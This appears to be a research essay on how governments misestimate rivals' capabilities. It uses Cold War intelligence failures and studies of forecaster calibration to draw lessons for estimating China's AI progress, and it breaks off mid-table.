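More suspiciously, both estimates suited the policy of the moment. The low figure came from a department that was defending export controls to Congress, and it made the controls look effective. The high figure came out when the White House was explaining why it had relaxed them. Officials may have chosen estimates to fit their policies, but with only two cases, it could also be a coincidence. Bloomberg's source said the finding came before the decision, but anyone defending a decision has reason to say so.

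The evidence that Nvidia influenced policy is stronger. Trump met Huang privately a few days before the announcement. In November 2026 Axios reported that Trump had three times approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China and that Lutnick had stalled them. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, cited three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. None of these reports says what Lutnick or Kessler believed about Huawei, and both men could have acted this way without thinking its chips were good.

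Similar wording is also poor evidence of influence. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and the intelligence agencies used the same date in their assessment that month. Both could have taken it from China's 2017 plan.

Lobbying may have more effect on which questions officials ask than on the numbers they use. "Can Huawei build a system as good as Nvidia's?" and "How much computing power can Huawei supply?" have very different answers, and a company can get officials to ask the first without misleading them. The CloudMatrix finding may be an example. An investigator who looked only for wrong numbers would miss this influence, but meeting notes and early drafts of the analysis Moolenaar asked for might show who first proposed comparing single systems.

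Officials have also resisted companies' claims. The intelligence official who heard about the Manhattan Project dismissed it as a sales pitch. In his July 2021 order on competition, Biden rejected the argument that America needs monopolies of its own to match foreign ones. Gregory Allen, an expert on chip controls who supports them, told The Wire China that Nvidia had damaged its credibility in Congress by making claims that were very hard to believe. If he is right, exaggeration may lead officials to dismiss even a company's accurate figures.

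### Interested parties and opposed lobbies

A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it but a poor reason to assume it is false. Nvidia was closer to the truth about Huawei's output than the Commerce Department was, and OpenAI's private estimate of its lead held up fairly well when R1 came out. Companies that compete with Chinese firms have good information about them and strong reasons to collect it.

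Claims that go against a company's interest deserve more weight, but even these can mislead. When Huawei's chief executive said that Americans were exaggerating how good its chips were, he sounded candid because Huawei wants customers, but the company also wants to avoid tighter export controls. Chinese executives who complain about a chip shortage may be telling the truth and also hoping to get more chips.

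Companies that lobby on opposite sides can correct each other. An official who read both Nvidia's report and Anthropic's paper would learn that Huawei makes far more chips than the Commerce Department had said, and that those chips together have a small fraction of the computing power of Nvidia's. Neither company had much reason to stress the other's point.

This works only if officials hear both sides equally. If China is really seven months behind, and one lobby says three months while the other says eleven, an official who gives them equal weight will estimate seven months. But one who hears from the first lobby four times as often, and averages what they hear, will estimate 4.6. Nvidia's lawyer reportedly spoke to officials several times a day, and few supporters of chip controls probably had that much access to the Commerce Department.

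Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about whether export controls work, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the defence contractors all say China intends to win the AI race. The doubters are mostly academics and think-tank researchers, and no company with a large lobbying budget seems to have much to gain from agreeing with them. Officials are therefore more likely to hear both sides of the argument about Huawei's chips than about Beijing's intentions, and any bias from lobbying probably makes China look more set on racing than it is.

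Chinese companies presumably lobby their government too. Huawei gains if officials think its chips can replace Nvidia's. ByteDance and Tencent gain if officials doubt this, because the government is then more likely to approve imports. Beijing's compromise in August, which let in some H200s but kept most of them abroad, is consistent with the government having listened to both sides. Nobody outside the government knows whether either side changed officials' estimate of how good Huawei's chips are.

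## The record of estimates of rival weapons programmes

Governments keep most of their estimates of rival AI secret, but they have declassified many old estimates of rival weapons. Historians can measure the errors in these old estimates by comparing them with what the rival really had, while outsiders can only guess at the errors in estimates of AI. Most of the declassified estimates are American. Garthoff notes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that we still have too little information about Soviet estimates of the West. The available evidence suggests that Moscow considerably exaggerated both the West's strength and its readiness to start a war.

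### The German and Soviet atomic bombs

During the Second World War, many American scientists feared that Germany was ahead in the race to build an atomic bomb. German researchers had made important advances in nuclear fission in the late 1930s, and Germany had since captured laboratories and materials across Europe. But German work was still at the basic research stage in the spring of 1945, according to Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues in *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Vince Houghton's history of atomic intelligence.

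One of the reviewers, Joshua Rovner, describes how American officials explained away the evidence that there was no large German programme. When German physicists published on subjects the United States censored, the Americans concluded that Berlin was trying to deceive them. British codebreakers read thousands of German messages and found no convincing sign of a bomb project, but the Americans gave this little weight because they had no direct access to the source. The American unit, under General Leslie Groves, existed only to look for a German bomb, and Rovner suspects this made it slower than agencies with broader duties to accept that there wasn't one.

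The error lasted until November 1944. The Alsos Mission, a team of scientists and soldiers who followed the Allied armies, then found documents in Strasbourg that convinced its members Germany would not get the bomb. By then the Allies had attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material for nuclear reactors, with three commando raids and 140 bombers. Rovner thinks the mistake did little harm, since the Allies were already committed to destroying the German army. Fear of a German bomb had also driven the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, and the project continued after the fear had gone.

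American officials made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, underestimating how quickly it would build a bomb. An intelligence paper from the late 1940s, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even remotely possible. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test in July 1945. The estimate's most probable date implied a lag of about eight years.

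The analysts knew that the Soviet bomb project existed, but they could not tell how far it had got. They had learned that its slow progress worried the Soviet leadership in the summer of 1947. American officials doubted that the Soviet Union had enough enriched uranium, or the industry to make more, and they thought science could not thrive under Stalin. Groves guessed that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb because he had a low opinion of its industry, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*. Soviet intelligence was better informed. Stalin had known about the American project since about September 1941, Peter Grace said in an interview on SpyCast (2026).

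In 1945, several American scientists and diplomats predicted that the Soviet Union could test a bomb by 1949. Officials ignored them, partly because many of the forecasters wanted to put atomic energy under international control. Nancy Gallagher, another of the reviewers, argues that Groves and his allies also had a motive for believing that the Soviet programme was slow, because a lasting American monopoly would reduce the need for an agreement with Moscow.

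Houghton blames the failure on the break-up of Groves's centralised intelligence organisation after the war. The reviewers are not persuaded, because a central office staffed by people who expected the first Soviet bomb in 1953 would have produced the same estimate. They put more weight on access, since an Alsos team could question German scientists once the army had captured them, but no American team could do that in the Soviet Union.

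After American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the Soviet test, Louis Johnson, the defense secretary, at first refused to believe that it had happened. Three days before President Truman announced the test, a CIA office produced a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The government abolished that office the following year. The missed test was probably not the only reason, since *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes repeated investigations that condemned the office's work.

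The test also helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 government paper that called for massive military spending. Moscow had kept its project secret, hoping to avoid such a reaction. But the test probably changed American policy less than this suggests. Truman had commissioned a study of faster bomb production in July 1949, before the test. In October the study recommended the increase and described it as a continuation of earlier plans.

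American analysts then made the opposite error and overestimated the Soviet arsenal. In 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 usable bombs and forecast that it would have 200 by mid-1954, a figure the agency soon raised to 245. Garthoff calls the forecast somewhat inflated and says that the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons in 1950. Many people who had underestimated DeepSeek overcorrected in a similar way after it released R1.

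### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the early 1950s the American armed services still supplied most of the intelligence about their Soviet counterparts. The Air Force therefore took the lead in estimating Soviet bombers and missiles, and high estimates helped it argue for more of its own.

Between 1955 and 1957, US analysts projected that the Soviet Union would field 700 to 800 heavy bombers capable of reaching the United States. It never had more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers. The analysts had little information about Soviet aircraft production and made mistaken assumptions about what Moscow wanted. Their projections led to a public outcry over a "bomber gap". The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's figures, but its analysts then studied U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet aircraft factories. By 1958 they had shown that the gap did not exist.

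During the same years, analysts underestimated the number of Soviet medium bombers, which could reach Europe but needed refuelling in the air to threaten America. They expected the force to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice as large. They also overestimated the tanker fleet that would refuel these bombers. A 1954 estimate forecast 850 tankers by 1959, but the Soviet Union acquired only about 70. Garthoff attributes these errors to mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival has the same priorities as oneself. Washington cared most about weapons that could cross oceans, while Moscow was at least as worried about the American and allied forces near its borders.

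In their first estimates, made from 1954 to early 1957, American analysts expected Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Analysts then brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959 and began to forecast a very rapid build-up. The table gives the upper end of their forecasts.

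| Date of forecast | Source | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | All agencies | 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | All agencies | 700 by mid-1963 | No more than 209 |
| December 1960 | Air Force | 1,200 by mid-1965 | 209 |
| June 1961 | All agencies | 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | 1,450 by mid-1966 | Not reached until 1971 |

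Radar stations in Turkey could follow Soviet missile tests, but analysts knew little about production and even less about Soviet plans. When the tests stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought the pause meant that the missile had problems. Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better model. Analysts face a similar puzzle when a Chinese AI developer releases nothing for two months.

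The "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, became an issue in the 1960 American presidential election. In December 1960 Air Force intelligence warned that within 24 months Moscow might use its advantage to make America choose between war and backing down. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had no such lead. A crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba did occur within the 24 months, but it arose from Soviet weakness in long-range weapons, and Moscow backed down.

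The Air Force, which had the most to gain from high forecasts, made the least accurate ones. The Army and Navy had less to gain from an Air Force build-up, and their forecasts were consistently more accurate. But self-interest can't fully explain the errors, because State Department intelligence didn't buy missiles and its estimates were nearly as high as the Air Force's.

Aircraft and missile manufacturers also stood to gain from larger orders, so they had good reason to repeat the highest figures. It is much less clear that they influenced the estimates themselves. Garthoff attributes the missile gap mainly to poor information and a habit of assuming the worst. Analysts believed that an underestimate could lead to disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to unnecessary spending on defence.

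Even when analysts had good information, they could misjudge what Moscow wanted. In February 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to deploy 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe and Asia. They raised that forecast four times before they got it right in March 1963, when about 600 launchers were finished and 75 more were under construction. The number of launchers peaked at 709.

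Soviet troop numbers were also hard to estimate. The armed forces grew from under four million people in 1948 to nearly six million in 1952–53, then shrank to about four million by the late 1950s. American estimates stayed between 4 and 4.5 million through the early and middle 1950s, so they missed both the rise and much of the fall. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the true figure was 3.6 million, about 700,000 below the American estimate. The CIA asked the American services to justify their numbers, found that they often could not, and concluded that Khrushchev was "substantially correct".

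### Programmes with few visible signs

A biological weapons programme needs no launch sites or test explosions that a satellite could photograph. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, then expanded its work on them. Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did medical research. Western governments suspected that the programme existed, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. But they badly underestimated its size until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The American and British governments then pressed Moscow in private, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

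From outside, a laboratory that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines. Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI than missiles are, because a data centre that trains a new model also looks much like one that serves customers. Western agencies learned the laboratories' real purpose from someone who had worked inside the programme.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than American agencies had detected, as the Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* points out. The foundation was arguing for missile defences and wanted to show that the agencies were too optimistic, but no one seriously disputes this case. The agencies underestimated the programme partly because Iraq was enriching uranium by an old method that the United States had abandoned after the Second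 World War, so few analysts were looking for it.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Some of the visible evidence had been misleading. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most of the agencies believed they were for enriching uranium, but they were almost certainly for rockets.

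International inspectors were out of Iraq from 1998 until November 2002, and analysts remembered how much they had missed before 1991. They therefore took a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment, as Groves's team had in Germany. This time the mistake helped persuade Americans to support an invasion.

### Wohlstetter and the Soviet missile build-up

These famous cases can support either view of how governments err, so some researchers have scored many estimates together. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the think tank RAND, published "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" The article compared forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that American defense secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed. Wohlstetter found that most of the forecasts had been too low, so he rejected the common belief that American officials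 always exaggerated the Soviet threat.

The Soviet Union went from 209 ICBM launchers in 1965 to 1,450 in 1971, a faster increase than US analysts had expected. Pulcini (2022), in *Breaking the ONE*, describes how this growth damaged confidence in the estimates. In 1967 analysts had to raise their forecast for the mid-1970s well above the previous year's.

James Schlesinger, who later ran both the CIA and the Pentagon, offered an explanation in 1968, which Balzer (2024) summarises. In the 1950s Americans had imagined the Soviets as people who understood only force, and feared Soviet nuclear dominance. In the 1960s they imagined the Soviets as reasonable partners like themselves, and expected Moscow to forgo a costly build-up.

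Wohlstetter's result depends heavily on the period he studied. His sample of forecasts starts in the early 1960s, so it excludes the missile gap, the largest overestimate of the Cold War. Officials also made new forecasts of the same build-up every year, so the long run of low ones may reflect a single misjudgment about how many missiles Moscow wanted.

Launcher counts also leave out quality, which some officials overestimated during the same years. In 1969 Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, told Congress that a large Soviet missile, the SS-9, had or would soon have several warheads that could each hit a different target. The claim supported his case for a missile defence system. The analysts who wrote the national estimates disagreed and refused to change their conclusion under pressure. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the Soviet Union first deployed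 a missile with such warheads in 1974.

The pressure did affect how the analysts presented their conclusions. Richard Helms, the CIA director, had them add compromise wording to the 1969 estimate, which also carried dissenting footnotes from several agencies. A White House aide complained that the text seemed to be "a strenuous exercise in avoiding meaningful conclusions".

Wohlstetter's article prompted the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency to formally ask for action on the shortcomings of the estimates, and in 1976 the government let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, write a competing assessment of Soviet forces. Most of the panel's members were hardliners, and scholars usually cite the exercise as an example of political interference in intelligence.

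By then some forecasts were far too high again. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had roughly 2,200 ICBM warheads, about as many as the United States, and was adding about 500 a year. At that rate it would have had about 7,200 ten years later, but some intelligence projections went as high as 14,000. Many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Podvig concludes that the United States seriously overestimated the Soviet force and that the window never existed.

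### Studies of nuclear programmes

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined American estimates of foreign nuclear weapons programmes in "Misestimation" (2014). An earlier version, "Misunderestimation" (2006), compares American intelligence estimates with the actual progress of programmes in 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. Overestimates were much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates. The paper attributes the overestimates mainly to policy, and to a lesser extent to the agencies' culture and organisation.

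This result is more striking because the sample includes only countries that tried to build the bomb, which excludes every false alarm about a country that never tried. The sample also excludes cases where analysts correctly said that a country was not interested, so it probably makes the agencies look less accurate than they were.

Alex Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion after comparing how American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. Bollfrass's summary in Good Authority reports that the American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while the West and East German estimates were wrong about half the time. Among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates. Bollfrass treats Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

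Miller (2021) helps explain the disagreement. It scores close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries intended to build nuclear weapons. An assessment counts as correct if analysts put the odds above 50% and the country pursued the bomb within the stated period, usually ten years, or if they put the odds below 50% and it did not. Close to 80% were correct. The error counts below are derived from the percentages in the study's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*.

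| Period | Assessments | Correct | False alarms | Missed programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 49% | 18 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 87% | 8 | 13 |

In the late 1950s, false alarms outnumbered missed programmes by more than four to one, but in the 1960s missed programmes were somewhat more common. A study that puts more weight on early estimates will therefore tend to find overestimates, and one that starts in the 1960s will tend to find underestimates. This probably explains only part of the difference between Bollfrass and the 2006 paper, because whether a country intends to build a bomb and how close it is to having one are different things to measure.

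The early false alarms were mostly about countries such as West Germany, Japan, Sweden and Italy, which had strong industry or science but did not build the bomb. Analysts saw that these countries could build it but gave too little weight to the reasons they might not want to. Visible resources therefore led to overestimates in these cases, whereas analysts who thought little of Soviet industry had underestimated the Soviet Union.

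Predictions that analysts made with complete certainty also became more reliable. Of the 14 they made in 1957–58, only 43% came true, compared with 94% of the 31 they made in the 1960s. For the countries that the agencies had made priority targets in 1958, the average squared error of the stated probabilities fell from 0.52 to 0.065. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25, so the early estimates of these countries were much worse than guessing.

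Miller concludes that the agencies became more accurate because they learned from their early failures. New spy satellites probably do not explain the improvement, because they mostly photographed other countries and photographs reveal little about intentions. Analysts also did not become more accurate by avoiding clear predictions, because the share of assessments too vague to score, about a fifth overall, was slightly higher in the 1950s.

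Hidden programmes could still surprise the improved agencies. The CIA missed Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, and other countries' agencies did even worse, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*. Bollfrass found that estimates were less accurate for large, complex programmes, even though there was more information about them, and for programmes that relied on imports, even though imports seem easier to track. British and American intelligence watched the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan from early in his career, yet underestimated Pakistan's progress. Strict international inspections made estimates more accurate, even when the inspectors checked only a country's declared sites.

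### Did the errors lean in one direction?

The well-known cases do not lean consistently either way.

| Case | What analysts believed beforehand | Direction of error | What ended it | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | German science was superior | Overestimate | Captured documents | Over 2 years |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Soviet industry was backward | Underestimate | Radioactive particles | 4 years |
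| Soviet heavy bombers | Moscow wanted what Washington wanted | Overestimate | Spy planes | 3 years |
| Soviet ICBMs to 1961 | Sputnik showed that Moscow was ahead | Overestimate | Satellites | 4 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | Moscow was probably breaking the treaty on a small scale | Underestimate | A defector | Over 10 years |
| Iraq before 1991 | Iraq was still far from a bomb | Underestimate | Inspectors | Several years |
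| Iraq in 2002 | Iraq had hidden weapons before | Overestimate | Searches after the invasion | 1–2 years |

When a rival's progress was hidden, analysts seem to have relied on what they already believed about the rival. Those who admired German science expected a German bomb, and those who looked down on Soviet industry expected delays in the Soviet programme. This pattern deserves some caution, because historians who know which way an estimate went wrong can usually find an earlier belief to match.

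Famous cases are also a poor sample, because people study the largest and most damaging errors. Garthoff lists nine smaller American errors from the 1950s that had little influence on policy. Analysts overestimated the growth of the submarine fleet, aircraft carriers, fighters, early nuclear stockpiles and, later in the decade, troop numbers. They underestimated military spending, medium bombers, uranium production and, early in the decade, troop numbers. These five overestimates and four underestimates are roughly what one would expect from analysts with no overall bias.

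There is better evidence that errors reversed direction after a surprise. Analysts underestimated the Soviet bomb before 1949 and overestimated the stockpile a year later. They overestimated Soviet missiles until 1961, underestimated them for much of the 1960s, and overestimated them again in the 1970s. In Iraq, they missed a real programme and later believed in one that did not exist. A government that has just underestimated a rival may therefore be more likely to overestimate it next. But Miller's results show that agencies can also learn without overcorrecting. After 1958 they gave far fewer false alarms, and missed only a few more programmes than they wrongly predicted.

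### Where the comparison with AI fails

Anyone can test a released AI model such as Kimi K3, which Americans could not do with a Soviet missile. Estimates of released models should therefore be much more accurate than most Cold War estimates of weapons. The Cold War cases are a better guide to errors about unreleased models, which a rival can hide as the Soviet Union hid its laboratories.

AI also changes much faster than missile forces did. The mistaken belief in a missile gap lasted about four years before satellites corrected it, and a launch site found by satellite in 1961 would usually still be there in 1962. K3.1 Pro's lag nearly doubled in its first six weeks. If analysts took four years to correct an error about a rival's AI, the correction would come many model generations too late.

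Cold War analysts shared units for measuring weapons. They argued about which Soviet bombers could reach America, but they agreed on what a launcher was, so they could say that the Air Force's forecast for 1965 was more than five times too high. Atomic tests were clearer still, because a country had either carried one out or not. AI capability has no such unit and no single test that marks success, so even years later analysts may disagree about whether an estimate was wrong.

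The number of missiles also depended more on a decision by the rival's leaders than the number of AI copies does. Moscow could have built many more of its first ICBMs but chose not to, so much of the missile gap was an error about intentions. An AI developer that has trained a good model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Errors about how widely a rival will use its AI are therefore more likely to come from misjudging its compute than errors about Soviet missiles were to come from misjudging Soviet factories.

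The exclusion of scientists after 1945 is a closer parallel. The people who best understood Soviet progress were outside the government, and officials distrusted them for their political views. Many of the people who best understand AI now work for companies, and officials may distrust them for that, as the White House apparently distrusted Collin Burns at CAISI. Rovner doubts that reorganising agencies would do much to prevent such mistakes. He recommends informal programmes that teach intelligence officers about science and scientists about intelligence, so that each is more likely to listen to the other when a breakthrough comes.

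## Studies of how analysts and officials judge uncertain evidence

Cold War files show that American agencies both overestimated and underestimated their rivals. To find out why people make such errors, researchers have scored thousands of judgments by officials and analysts and read the papers of leaders who had to judge an enemy. Little of this work concerns AI, so most of its lessons for estimates of China's AI are inferences.

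### Calibration

Analysts are well calibrated when the probabilities they give match how often the events happen. If an analyst gives ten forecasts a 90% chance each, nine should come true. If only six do, the analyst is overconfident, and if all ten do, the analyst is slightly underconfident. An overconfident analyst can either overestimate or underestimate a rival. Someone who is 90% sure that China is a year behind may be just as overconfident as someone who is 90% sure that it has caught up.

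Researchers also use the Brier score, the same average squared error that Miller used for nuclear forecasts. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 officials at military colleges and schools run by Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. About three quarters were serving officers. Each official was given 30 to 40 statements, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when the officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

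About two thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. The statements they judged more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Using words instead of numbers did not reduce the overconfidence. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, while the standards of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) require at least 95% for that term.

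The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman randomly split a group in half and asked the two halves opposite questions. One half might estimate the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chances that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%.

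If this also holds for AI, officials would overestimate the chance of whichever outcome they are asked about. Their estimates would be about five percentage points too high whether they were asked if China will have the best model by next summer or if America will. An office that looks only for a secret Chinese breakthrough would be too ready to believe in one, and an office that asks only whether export controls are holding China back would be too ready to believe that they are.

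### Why Canadian analysts did better

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found nearly the opposite among working analysts. They studied 1,514 forecasts from reports on the Middle East and Africa by 15 Canadian government analysts. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of the reports, and two outside experts later judged whether each predicted event had happened.

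| | Friedman | Mandel and Barnes |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2015–2023 | 2005–2011 |
| Judgments | 63,130, mostly about current facts | 1,514, all forecasts |
| Conditions | Quick survey answers | Reports that managers reviewed |
| Average Brier score | 0.280 | 0.074 |
| Confidence | Much too high | Somewhat too low |
| Lean | Towards false alarms | Almost none |

In 94% of cases, the Canadian analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes could remove nearly two thirds of the calibration error by treating a stated 75% as 90% and a stated 90% as certain, with matching changes at the low end. The average forecast was within one percentage point of the percentage of events that happened, so the analysts predicted neither too many events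 nor too few.

The two groups had very different tasks. Friedman's officials had to answer every question, whether or not they knew the subject, and had little reason to work hard on their answers. The Canadians were specialists who could presumably leave out questions they had no view on, and they had to defend their judgments to a manager.

Forecasters seem to do better when they have to answer for their work. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different rules in a ten-month tournament. Those accountable for their forecasts or their methods did better than those accountable for neither.

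The Canadians may also have had easier questions. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that 96% of the Canadian forecasts were for less than a year ahead and that more than half were almost perfect. Experts rated the difficulty of each question only after the event, when many things look obvious. However, a follow-up study of 2,013 Canadian forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found that the forecasts were good but underconfident, and it found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason.

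Estimates of released AI models probably have more in common with the Canadian forecasts, because specialists make them and learn within months how wrong they were. The specialists may never learn how wrong their estimates of internal models were. The officials who read the estimates are more like the people Friedman tested. An official who reads that China is eight months behind, give or take three, may well remember only the eight months.

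Brief training made officials' judgments more accurate, but they still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Officials who first spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not (lower scores are better).

### Relying on what can be counted

For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out what evidence people used to judge an enemy's long-term intentions. The documents covered British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies.

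Leaders gave most weight to vivid evidence, especially their own impressions from meeting the other side's leaders. Intelligence agencies relied on counts of weapons and troops, because they had spent years building expertise in such counts and nobody had a straightforward way to measure intentions. Yarhi-Milo does not try to determine whether the leaders or the agencies were right.

Chips and data centres are the nearest AI equivalent of those weapons counts. Analysts who rely on them underestimate a developer with few chips and good methods, and overestimate one that wastes its chips. Analysts who rely on test scores, which are also easy to count, underestimate any developer that is holding back its best model.

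Some evidence suggests that intelligence agencies judging rival AI focus on what they can count. JPMorganChase blames this habit for the surprise over DeepSeek's R1, but no agency has published an estimate that would confirm this. Outside researchers do focus on what can be counted. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes an intelligence unit that would track data centres' electricity use, chip smuggling and the leading Chinese researchers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls model tests the obvious way to measure Chinese capabilities, then asks several questions about chip production and smuggling. The answers would be useful but would reveal very little about a better training method.

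The finding about leaders suggests that they may make a different error, giving too little attention to steady progress and too much to a single release. A free chatbot that shows its reasoning, as R1 did, is far more vivid than a table of scores, and so is a conversation with a chief executive. Nobody has tested whether this happens with AI.

### Assuming the rival works as we do

Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argues that people interpret other governments partly through their experience of their own. He cites an experiment in which business executives read the same facts about a company and said what would be best for the company as a whole. Their answers largely reflected their own departments.

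American developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), so Americans may expect China to be doing the same. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading", and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the United States as obsessed with AGI. If these articles are right, Americans overestimate how determined Beijing is to build AGI first.

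This evidence is directly about AI, but it concerns intentions, and some evidence points the other way. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes Chinese efforts to reach the same goal by having AI improve itself, although it reports that China is not thought to be close. Mirror-imaging also explains only sincere mistakes. Rendall and colleagues think that some people who warn about China believe what they say, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat, and that companies have commercial reasons to do so.

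The same habit of assuming that one lab works like another can make analysts underestimate or overestimate a rival's capabilities. Analysts who assumed that DeepSeek needed as much compute as OpenAI would have underestimated R1. But an analyst who knows that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview internal for six weeks may assume that Moonshot waits as long. If Moonshot waits only two weeks, the analyst will credit it with a month of hidden progress that it has not made.

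Jervis suggests that governments overestimate how centralised and coordinated other governments are, because they see the final policy but not the arguments behind it. Analysts who made this mistake about AI would treat China's chips as one stock that Beijing can direct at will. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba compete for those chips, so the analysts would overestimate what any one of these companies could train.

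### Holding to an earlier estimate

People tend to fit new evidence into what they already believe, and Jervis expects them to do so most when the evidence is ambiguous. In an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, people were briefly shown playing cards, some in the wrong colour for their suit. They took longer to recognise a red spade than a normal card, and at first often mistook the red spade for a normal card.

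Fitting new evidence into existing beliefs can be sensible, since an analyst who rewrote an estimate after every rumour would do badly. Jervis notes that Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action into his existing beliefs just as Neville Chamberlain did, though Churchill's beliefs happened to be correct.

Analysts who update too slowly underestimate a rival that is catching up and overestimate one that is falling behind. Suppose China's true lag drops from eight months to four and stays there, and that every three months analysts correct a quarter of their remaining error. After the first correction they will estimate a lag of 7 months, after the second 6.25, and after a year still about 5.3, so they will underestimate China throughout. If the lag had grown from four months to eight instead, they would have overestimated China by the same amounts.

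There is fairly good evidence for this mechanism in the case of AI, at least in public debate. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, many commentators still used CAISI's April estimate of eight months, although newer measurements gave four to six.

Jervis adds that people can more easily keep their existing views when contradictory evidence arrives in small pieces, because they can explain away each piece. They are more likely to change their minds if it all arrives at once. Evidence about DeepSeek arrived gradually through its earlier papers and press coverage, then all at once with R1. Jervis's mechanism therefore predicts that observers will make small adjustments to their views for long periods, then a sudden large one.

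Some revisions have been large. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap, "once estimated at 12-14 months", has narrowed to two or three months. Much of that narrowing was real, but the new figure is below the four-month minimum that Epoch AI measured, so by Epoch AI's measurements it overestimates China.

### Guarding against the last mistake

American intelligence agencies faced criticism for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for believing that Iraq had hidden weapons. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argue that such criticism mostly teaches agencies to change how much evidence they need before raising an alarm, requiring less after a missed threat and more after a false alarm. They sum up the lesson in a 2014 article as "don't make the last mistake".

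A simple model shows why this does not make agencies more accurate. Suppose analysts score each case by how strongly the evidence points to a hidden Chinese breakthrough. The scores average 0 when there is no breakthrough and 1 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

| Analysts warn if the score is above | False alarms when there is no breakthrough | Missed breakthroughs |
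|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
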